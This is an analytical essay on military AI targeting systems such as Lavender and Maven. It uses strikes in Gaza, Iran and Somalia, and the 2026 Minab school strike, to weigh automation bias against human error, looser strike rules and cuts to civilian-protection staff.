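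Israel's leaders may also have issued the order because they knew that the software could supply targets, but the published orders contain too little of their reasoning to test this. The records support the narrower conclusion that orders gave mid-ranking officers formal authority, that software gave them more cases to use it on, and that in units where a name in Lavender was enough, some of the real authority passed to whoever had compiled the list.

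### An estimate that could move a decision

A limit of 20 civilians works only if officers know roughly how many people are in a building. According to 17 of Kingsley's sources, the military often estimated this with a simple statistical model. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to work out what share of the residents had stayed in each. Officers then assumed that people had left a particular building at the same rate as they had left the surrounding area.

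Dwoskin describes what seems to be a version of this model that used a traffic light. In a campaign against about 50 buildings, the light turned green if no more than a quarter of the residents remained, and the case could then go to a commander. A soldier who used the system objected that it did not account for children without phones or phones without power.

On 16 November 2023, Israel struck a large house in Gaza City. It said it was targeting a tunnel. The house had 16 residents before the war. If a quarter of them had stayed, the method would have estimated that four people were inside. Two survivors told the Times that 52 people were inside, because relatives had moved in, and that at least 42 died.

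Under the order of 7 October, a mid-ranking officer could approve a strike that endangered four people but not one that endangered 52. If the estimate was too low, a mid-ranking officer could therefore approve a strike that should have gone to a senior commander. The Times did not report who approved this strike or what estimate they had.

Officers' reliance on the model was also hard to correct. American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about it from November, and Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to make more use of drones to look for civilians. The military rarely tried to count the dead after strikes, so officers had almost no way to learn how accurate the estimates were. The volume of strikes made this worse. Several hours often passed between the estimate and the strike. In one case, the target had left during the seven hours since the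 last check, and the bomb killed two women. The model was much simpler than Lavender, so people can rely too heavily on a machine's output even when nobody would call the machine intelligent.

### From analysts to engineers

Before the war, Israel had also begun to change who did the analysis. Unit 8200, its signals intelligence service, intercepts and interprets communications. Yossi Sariel, its commander from 2021, had argued in a book that technology could replace 80 per cent of foreign-language intelligence analysts within five years. Three people told Dwoskin that under Sariel and other intelligence leaders, the unit cut Arabic specialists, removed several leaders who seemed to resist AI, and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining.

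According to one person, 60 per cent of the unit's staff worked in engineering and technical roles by October 2023, twice the share a decade earlier. That share does not show how many analysts the unit had. Staff in other roles would have fallen from 70 to 40 per cent of the total, but their number would have stayed the same if the unit had grown by three-quarters. The reported cuts to Arabic specialists are therefore better evidence that the unit lost analysts.

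An internal audit found that some of the software for processing Arabic missed key slang. Hamas members often used *batikh*, the word for watermelon, to mean a bomb, and the software could not distinguish coded conversations from ones about fruit. An Arabic specialist might have known the difference from the speaker or the season, and the unit may have lost some of that expertise.

Analysts could click on a prediction to see the information behind it, but senior commanders received daily reports that did not show whether a finding came from software or a human source. One former senior official doubted that even the people who wrote the reports knew. Labels like those of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency would have let commanders tell the difference.

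Two former senior commanders blamed the emphasis on AI for much of Israel's surprise on 7 October. Junior analysts could once take a warning past their immediate superiors to the top. Before the attack, an experienced analyst who had found Hamas's plans could not get a meeting with the unit's leaders in time. This is evidence that the leaders did not listen to her, but they might have ignored her without AI. The officers who blame AI may also have personal motives, since some of their colleagues lost influence in the reorganisation.

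### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was much faster, and much less is known about how strikes were approved. With Maven's help, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven, according to CSIS. On 11 March the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, put the total at more than 5,500 (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, 2026). According to Klare, the White House reported on 8 April that American forces had hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

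| Period | Targets struck (approximate) | Average per day | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First 24 hours** | 1,000 | 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| **Rest of the period to 11 March** | 4,500 | 410 | 3.5 minutes |
| **12 March to day 38** | 7,500 | 290 | 5 minutes |

A rate of 1,000 strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds. This interval measures only how often weapons hit, not how long someone had to consider each target, because many officers can work on different targets at once and can finish before the first aircraft takes off.

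If a single board had validated all 1,000 targets before the war, working eight hours a day, it could have spent 48 minutes on each target over 100 days, or less than five minutes over ten days. The strikes would have come every 86 seconds in both cases.

At least part of the first day's target list existed before the war began. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that American and Israeli officers, after long consultations, had included an opening attack on Iran's top leaders in their war plan. They changed the timing at the last minute, when Israel learned that a meeting of those leaders had moved from the evening to the morning. Israeli aircraft carried out the attack, so it may not belong in the American count.

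Preparing targets in advance gives staff time to check them, but it does not prove that they did. Staff can approve a long list in bulk, and a target that was valid when it was listed may have changed by the day of the attack. That second possibility is central to the inquiry into the Minab school strike.

Strikes later in the war may have received less scrutiny than earlier ones, even though they were less frequent. Klare writes that Maven could review damage reports and produce new target lists in minutes. An officer who received a new target that morning might have had only a few minutes to examine it. To check this, an investigator would need to know how many of the 13,000 targets were listed before 28 February, and how long the others waited between proposal and approval.

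Cooper said on 11 March that people would always make the final decisions. At a Pentagon briefing on 16 April, he said that humans were "always in the loop" (New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026)). Both statements are consistent with what officials have said about Maven, which proposed targets, units to strike them and plans of attack for a user to approve. But "in the loop" could describe a lawyer and three analysts who argued over a building for an hour, or one officer who clicked on the top option. Little is public about which ranks approved which kinds of target, how many people looked at each target, or how often they rejected one.

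Cooper also said that AI had reduced some processes from hours or days to seconds. Some of that time may have been saved without shortening anyone's deliberation. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), by the US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, cites the head of Air Force special operations, who said that threat warnings now reached aircrews in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. Faster warnings help pilots even if nobody judges targets any faster. Brennan still thinks that analysts must know when to question the machine's recommendations.

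Other former officials doubt that speed brought the result leaders expected. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Iran was still attacking American forces in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told him that the systems mainly produce as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. If he is right, leaders misjudged what strikes could achieve, a judgement nobody had delegated to the software.

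### Somalia before and after Maven

Somalia allows a rough comparison of strikes before and after US forces began using AI there. Katrina Manson reports that US special forces at Baledogle Airbase began using Maven's computer vision in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars, compares alleged American strikes in the two years before that month with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results.

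| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| **Alleged US strikes** | 64 | 153 |
| **Minimum number of civilians killed** | 25 | 79 |
| **Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians** | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| **Minimum civilian deaths per strike** | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The last row follows from the first two. At the earlier average of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the larger number of strikes accounts for roughly two-thirds of the extra deaths. The rest reflect more deaths per strike, but that increase is uncertain. With so few strikes, chance alone would produce a difference as large as that between 1 in 7 and 1 in 5 about a quarter of the time. The figures don't support the claim that Maven made strikes safer, and they only weakly support the claim that it made each strike more dangerous.

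The appendix to *Back Again* (2023) explains that Airwars builds its records from news reports, military statements, other monitoring groups, social media and the government's answers to information requests. The study used 329 likely American strikes on al-Shabaab or al-Qaeda from the database, of which the US military had claimed only 245. Drawing on many sources helps Airwars record strikes that the military does not announce, but it can also lead to a strike being assigned to the wrong country. A Guardian article archived by News Sniffer cites a UN analysis of 74 air strikes in Somalia between January 2016 and October 2017, all within the "before" period. The analysis found 57 civilian casualties and attributed 42 of them to Kenyan forces.

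Official figures are not a reliable substitute. Mail & Guardian's *Civilian body count grows as US intensifies its war in Somalia* (2019) reports that the Pentagon told Congress its operations in Somalia had caused no civilian casualties in 2017, and that an Amnesty International investigation contradicted this. Defense One's *The Hidden Damage of Trump's Secret War in Somalia* (2019) describes a drone strike in the village of Illimey that allegedly killed five civilians in early December 2017, for which the military published no record. The strike's date matters because it is so close to Maven's arrival. If Airwars counts those deaths in the later period, moving them to the earlier one would reduce the increase in deaths from about 3.2 times to 2.5 times.

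### The looser rules of 2017

Looser rules for strikes are a strong rival explanation for the rise. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", according to The Intercept (2020). Until then, forces had needed near certainty that a strike would not kill or injure civilians. Shabibi acknowledges this change, and also that the administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes and that the military made more use of private contractors.

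Strikes were already increasing when Maven reached Baledogle near the end of Trump's first year in office. Purkiss (2018) counted at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia that year, more than three times as many as in the year before. The software cannot have started the increase, though it may have helped sustain it by finding more targets.

The study's dates make the two causes hard to separate, because its "before" period includes nine months under the looser rules. Splitting the data at March and December 2017 would help. A jump in strikes between those dates would point to the rules, and a second jump after December would be more consistent with an effect of Maven. But the second jump could also occur if commanders took months to make full use of their new freedom. Comparing Somalia with a country that had the same change of rules but no Maven would be a better test.

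The new rules also moved formal authority down the chain of command, much as the order of 7 October did in Gaza. In both places, strikes increased after a political decision to allow more risk to civilians, and software that could find more targets was already available or arrived soon afterwards.

Little is known about how carefully people in Somalia checked Maven's detections. Colin Carroll, who led its integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. Manson's book also reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers had trained the models on drone footage from there. A poor detector also does not necessarily lead to more wrong strikes if its users know it is poor and check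 what it marks.

### The van near Barisha

The sequence is known in more detail for one strike. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State group, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance focused on the compound. About 300 metres away, two men were driving their friend Barakat home from their work at an olive press.

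According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat told NPR that helicopters then hit the vehicle. His two friends died, and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

As far as the published account goes, Maven only marked a vehicle, and did so correctly. The ground commander had the authority to call in the attack, and someone had to judge that the people inside the vehicle were a threat. If Barakat's account is true, that judgement was wrong. The error would be automation bias only if the commander treated Maven's detection as evidence that the people inside were hostile. Nobody has published what he saw on the screen, what else he knew or how long he had to decide.

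Maven may still have been decisive, because the vehicle might have passed unnoticed without the detection. Software can lead to a strike by drawing attention to an object, even if it does not recommend the strike. A rule that regulates only recommendations would not cover such cases.

### Secrecy and overlapping changes

The Pentagon has not disclosed which strikes in Iraq, Syria and Somalia used Maven. Shabibi considers it almost impossible to establish AI's role in civilian harm across enough cases to draw conclusions. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims about Gaza unless the Israeli military gives them access to its systems. In both cases, outsiders cannot compare a proposal with the evidence that the approving officer opened.

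The US military is also publishing less about its strikes. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) reports that US Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025, though it had announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by 1 December. Anyone repeating the Airwars comparison for the current version of Maven would have to rely even more on local reports.

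Most of the Israeli sources are anonymous because describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel. But readers can't tell whether +972, the Post and the Times spoke to some of the same people, so their similar accounts may not be independent. Each source also knew mainly about their own unit. Together, the accounts make it likely that some units checked very little, but they can't show what share of strikes those units approved.

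More openness alone would not separate the effects of software from those of policy. In Gaza, a new war, looser rules, pressure for more targets and much heavier use of AI all began within days of one another. In Somalia, the new rules and Maven were introduced nine months apart. Monthly totals of the targets that the software proposed, and of those that officers approved under each set of rules, would help to separate these effects, and an armed force could publish them without naming any targets.

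## The Minab school strike: what investigators found about reliance on AI

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Pentagon investigators reportedly concluded that over-reliance on AI was one of the causes. The Pentagon has not published their findings or publicly accepted responsibility, so most of what is known comes from anonymous officials, satellite images and outside inquiries.

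### The strike and the death toll

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9.40 a.m. on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Staff at the school phoned parents to collect their children. One father left with his ten-year-old son and heard the explosions ten minutes later. The attack hit at least five buildings in a walled compound that the school shared with a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

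A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the strike was aimed at the school building, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission ruled out a stray missile and damage from the attack on the base. The US government rejects the findings, but if they are right, the weapon hit where it was aimed and the planners were mistaken about the building.

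Reported death tolls range from 156 to 182. Minab's prosecutor gave the lowest figure, cited in DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026), and CNN reported the highest in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

| Count | Deaths | Who it includes |
|---|---|---|
| **Minab's prosecutor, April** | 156 | 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, an unborn child, a bus driver and a clinic technician |
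| **Airwars, by July** | 157–168 | 157 people whom the group identified, including 123 children aged 13 or under |
| **Iranian state media, as AP reports it** | 168 | All the dead |
| **Iranian state media, as CNN reports it** | 182 | 168 children and 14 adults |

Airwars' range is the best documented, because the group spent months confirming identities. The UN mission's figures also fit the lower counts. The mission attributed at least 178 deaths to two American strikes, 22 of them in the town of Lamerd, which leaves 156 for Minab. The figure of 182 may come from mistaking the total of 168 for the number of children. Some early reports gave figures above Airwars' range, such as the "at least 175" in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026).

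### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building was once part of the base. Satellite images show a single compound in 2013, and a fence and separate entrance for the school in 2016, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found an outdoor play area in Google Earth images from as early as 2017. By 2018, commercial images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese state television summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Online maps had marked the building as a school since at least 2013, ProPublica reports.

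An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official database the armed forces use to develop targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, pointed out long-standing defects in 2020. Staff reviewed the building several times after the analyst's note, but nobody updated its database entry.

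Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026) reports the military's preliminary finding that US Central Command officers created the strike coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the database. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the planners' imagery was seven years old. An image from 2019 would already have shown the fence, the separate entrance and the play area. If that age is right, the planners' main problem may have been the building's old label, which nobody compared closely with the picture.

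Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform carried repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior commanders bypassed these alerts for "expediency". According to Cohen, two of the sources described a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. Analysts could not update everything in time.

An alert that a file is old applies to every neglected file, whether the building is now a school or still a barracks. The Decoder reports that some American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, so officers may have been used to working with old files. The 2019 note was far more useful because it concerned one building, but the people choosing targets apparently never saw it.

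Two later checks could have caught the mistake. One was optional vetting by the intelligence agencies. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command asked for it. The other was a review of targets 24 to 48 hours before the strike, which Albergotti (2026) describes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Reviewers who noticed something odd would normally have asked for computer vision software to compare old and new images of the site, which was the check best suited to finding a change. A reviewer who had only outdated information would have had little reason to ask for that comparison.

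The final check of a target against its folder would not have helped much either, because the folder had the correct building and coordinates but the wrong description of the building's use.

### What the Pentagon inquiry reportedly found

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to Bloomberg's investigation. Within a week, analysts had finished the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, the standard review after a strike. The preliminary finding of American responsibility leaked on 11 March. A general from outside Central Command led the main inquiry and submitted a report to the command in April. On 19 May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Members of Congress were still demanding the findings on 13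 July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

Bloomberg reported on 19 September that the investigators had found that flawed intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI all contributed to the strike. Officials said that some Central Command personnel had relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence about possible targets. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

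Palantir's reply and the investigators' finding could both be accurate, because the company described the limits of its responsibility and the investigators described what some users believed. The mismatch between the two would then be the problem. It would help to know why the users believed this. Their training may have left out what Maven does not check, or they may have drawn their own conclusion from seeing many sources on one screen.

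As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published the report. Bloomberg reported on 15 October that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told Pentagon staff the report would stay private until after the 3 November elections. Officials said the inquiry had been nearly complete for months. By comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul and to give details of it.

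While the report is secret, outsiders cannot tell how many people over-relied on Maven, what rank they held or whether any of them handled the Minab target. The last question matters most because an inquiry could find that officers across the command expected too much of the software without showing that this kept the school building on the target list.

The secrecy may also have slowed any correction. Cohen's sources said Central Command let only a few officers see what the investigators had learned in interviews, although other commanders were still striking Iran and could have used it. As of early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the usual third stage of the damage assessment, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency reviews all the relevant intelligence. An American official told CNN the inquiry was meant to replace that stage.

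The UN mission judged the strike more harshly than the leaked account of the inquiry does. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's view that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and amounted to recklessness. The mission said the United States had deliberately aimed at the building, which does not imply that the planners knew children were inside. Human Rights Watch (2026) had argued in March that the strike could not be put down to "a blameless mistake". Both judgements concern how much care people took, regardless of whether they used AI.

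### The case for blaming people

In March, while critics were blaming AI for the strike, Albergotti reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human error. They said the compound was probably a deliberate target, on a list the United States had compiled over decades. AI was mostly helping to find unknown or moving targets, and this one was fixed and already listed. They believed people had missed changes in the images and public information about the school, or had failed to add this information to the database. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since it can take in far more information and even an internet search might have exposed it.

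This account is more compatible with Bloomberg's than the headline suggests. Albergotti's sources explained how the school got onto the list, while Bloomberg's explained one reason nobody took it off. Wrongly assuming that software has checked a file is both a human error and overreliance on the software.

The sources also have an interest in where the blame falls. Palantir benefits if it falls on the data, and commanders benefit if it falls on the software, because CNN's sources said senior commanders had bypassed explicit warnings. An officer who knew a file was old and approved the strike anyway was accepting a risk, which is different from trusting Maven to find old files. Both could have happened at Central Command, but probably with different people. Records of who saw the alerts and who worked only in Maven would show who did which.

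Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who led Project Maven, told Albergotti that people risked relying too much on machine outputs and cutting short their own review. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill its posts. Even without Maven, a shortage of targeting staff would have made careful checking harder.

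### Cuts to civilian-protection staff

Another explanation is the loss of staff who worked to prevent this kind of error. From 2022 the Pentagon assigned about 200 people to reducing civilian harm, some of them in teams at the regional commands. ProPublica reports that about 90 per cent of this effort had been lost by March 2026. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, and the Pentagon then refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign.

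Former members told ProPublica that planning would have started months before the war, and that they would have mapped where civilians lived and worked and checked and updated the no-strike list. Such work should identify places like a school that has its own entrance and is marked on public maps.

The evidence that a full team would have found the error is weaker. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the centre's work on the no-strike list, but also that people there knew the list was out of date while he still worked there. The building's entry had been wrong for years by then, and no one had corrected it even with the staff in place. Bryant lost his post in the cuts and has become a public critic of the administration, though the other former officials who spoke to ProPublica made similar points.

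The cuts and the reliance on Maven may also be connected. When a headquarters loses the people who do a check, the remaining staff may assume that the software now does it. No published evidence shows that this happened at Central Command.

### Would the strike have happened without the software?

One way to weigh these explanations is to change one condition at a time and ask whether the missile would still have hit the school. The answers in this table are judgements based on the public record.

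| What changes | Would the strike still have happened? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| **The analyst's 2019 note reaches the target database** | Almost certainly not | Whether staff would have read the updated entry |
| **Commanders act on the alerts about old data** | Probably not | Whether analysts would have reached this file before the war |
| **Planners work from the same list without Maven** | Probably | Whether a slower process would have left this site until later |
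| **Staff know that Maven does not look for old data** | Uncertain | Whether anyone would have done the check instead |
| **Central Command keeps its ten-person team** | Less likely | Whether the team would have checked this site in time |

The first row has the strongest support, because military experts told Albergotti that officials would have removed the site from the list if they had identified it as a school. The wrong entry also predated Maven and did not depend on it. Klare reports that Maven helped pick priority targets, but even if it ranked the Minab compound near the top, it may only have ranked an entry that people had already got wrong. American forces have also hit protected buildings without such software. In 2015 an American gunship killed 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after what a military investigation called human and systems errors.

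The pace of the attack is the strongest reason to think Maven mattered. If CSIS is right that Maven multiplied the first day's targets by ten, planners without it could have prepared only about 100, and the compound might not have been among them. But a naval base 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz could have ranked high even on a much shorter list. Fewer targets might also have left analysts time to clear the alerts.

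A one-day delay could have changed the death toll. Iranian state media announced the closure of schools across the country at 10.15 that morning, so there would probably have been no pupils in the building on 1 March. Maven did not create the wrong entry, but if it let planners reach this target on the first morning, it may have contributed to the deaths even without making a wrong recommendation.

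### A check that nobody had been given

The aircraft experiments tested whether people accept wrong advice. At Central Command, people reportedly expected software to alert them to the problem, but the reply from Palantir, its supplier, suggests that the software was never given that function. This resembles an error of omission, except that in the usual case an alarm exists and fails, and here there seems to have been no alarm.

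Suppose that 100 of 1,000 targets have outdated files. If software flags 90 of those files and raises no false alarms, only ten of the 910 unflagged targets have outdated files, or about 1 per cent. If the software does not check for outdated files, all 1,000 targets are unflagged and 100 of them, or 10 per cent, have outdated files. The screen may look equally clear in both cases, so an officer who wrongly believes the software makes this check would underestimate the risk by a factor of about nine.

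Checking a sample of the software's recommendations would not expose this mistake, because every recommendation might correctly match the database. The officer would have to find out what the software does not examine, which is harder to learn from daily use, particularly when one map combines well over 100 sources. A user can easily assume that software showing an old record beside a new image has also compared the two.

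Several people and organisations shared responsibility for the data. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversaw the database, Central Command's officers created the coordinates, reviewers looked over the targets and commanders approved them. Published accounts do not identify anyone whose job was to check each file's age and content against current evidence and stop the strike if the two conflicted. Each person could reasonably have thought that someone else, or Maven, had made this check.

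Telling officers to be more sceptical of AI would only partly help, since a sceptical officer might still not know that the check was missing. A command could instead list every check a target needs and assign each one to a named person or a tested function. The display could show the date someone last verified a building's use, and mark unchecked files as "not checked" instead of leaving a blank that looks like approval.

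Some targeting specialists told the Los Angeles Times that software could do part of this work by automatically comparing target data with services such as Google Maps and sending anomalies to a person for review. That would probably have caught the Minab school, and an alert that a public map shows a school at the target's coordinates is harder to dismiss than an alert that a file is old. But commanders had reportedly disregarded the existing alerts, so a better alert would save lives only if somebody had the authority and time to act on it.

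On the public evidence, the United States relied too heavily on Maven, if the officials described that reliance accurately. The software gave no warning. Images and maps that could have corrected the file had been available for years, but no one seems to have used them for this target. As with the rocket warehouse, time pressure is a poor excuse, because the United States chose when to start the war and could have left unverified sites off the first day's list.

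### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

Two older cases show that people can misuse a military system in opposite ways. In the USS Vincennes case described earlier, the ship's system had recorded the Iranian airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacker might. The ship shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing its crew of two, and later an American F/A-18, killing the pilot. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as a missile designed to attack radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to fire early and trust the system. The inquiry thought the system would probably have changed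 its classification if they had waited.

| | Vincennes, 1988 | Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the system produced** | Correct data on the airliner's height | A wrong classification | Apparently no alert about the old file |
| **What people did** | Acted on their own wrong reading | Accepted the classification | Reportedly expected Maven to flag old data |
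| **Time to check** | Minutes | About a minute | Years for the file; at least a day for the final review |
| **What would have helped** | Closer attention to the system's data | A reason and time to doubt the system | A person or tested function assigned to check the file |

Telling people to trust machines less might have saved the Tornado, but it would have been the wrong lesson for the Vincennes. At Minab, it would have helped only if it had led someone to check the file.

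### How far one case can go

A thorough investigation of a single strike can show that a type of failure is possible and how it happened. The Minab case shows that a correct observation can remain in one American system for seven years while officers use a wrong entry in another. If the inquiry's reported finding is correct, the case also shows that staff in a real headquarters can depend on a software check that does not exist.

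The Minab strike can't show how common either problem is. Reporters and investigators studied it because so many children died. If an outdated file caused a missile to hit an abandoned warehouse, probably nobody outside the command would hear of it. The public also has no count of the strikes that officers cancelled because Maven showed them new information, so Minab alone can't show whether the software causes more of these errors than it prevents.

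The Pentagon could better estimate how many of its files on the 13,000 targets were outdated by drawing 300 at random and having analysts compare each with images from the day of the strike. If they found none outdated, the true share would very probably be below 1 per cent, or about 130 targets. If they found 30, the best estimate would be about 1,300. The analysts could also record who last verified each building, whether the file carried an alert, and which officers thought that Maven had already checked it.
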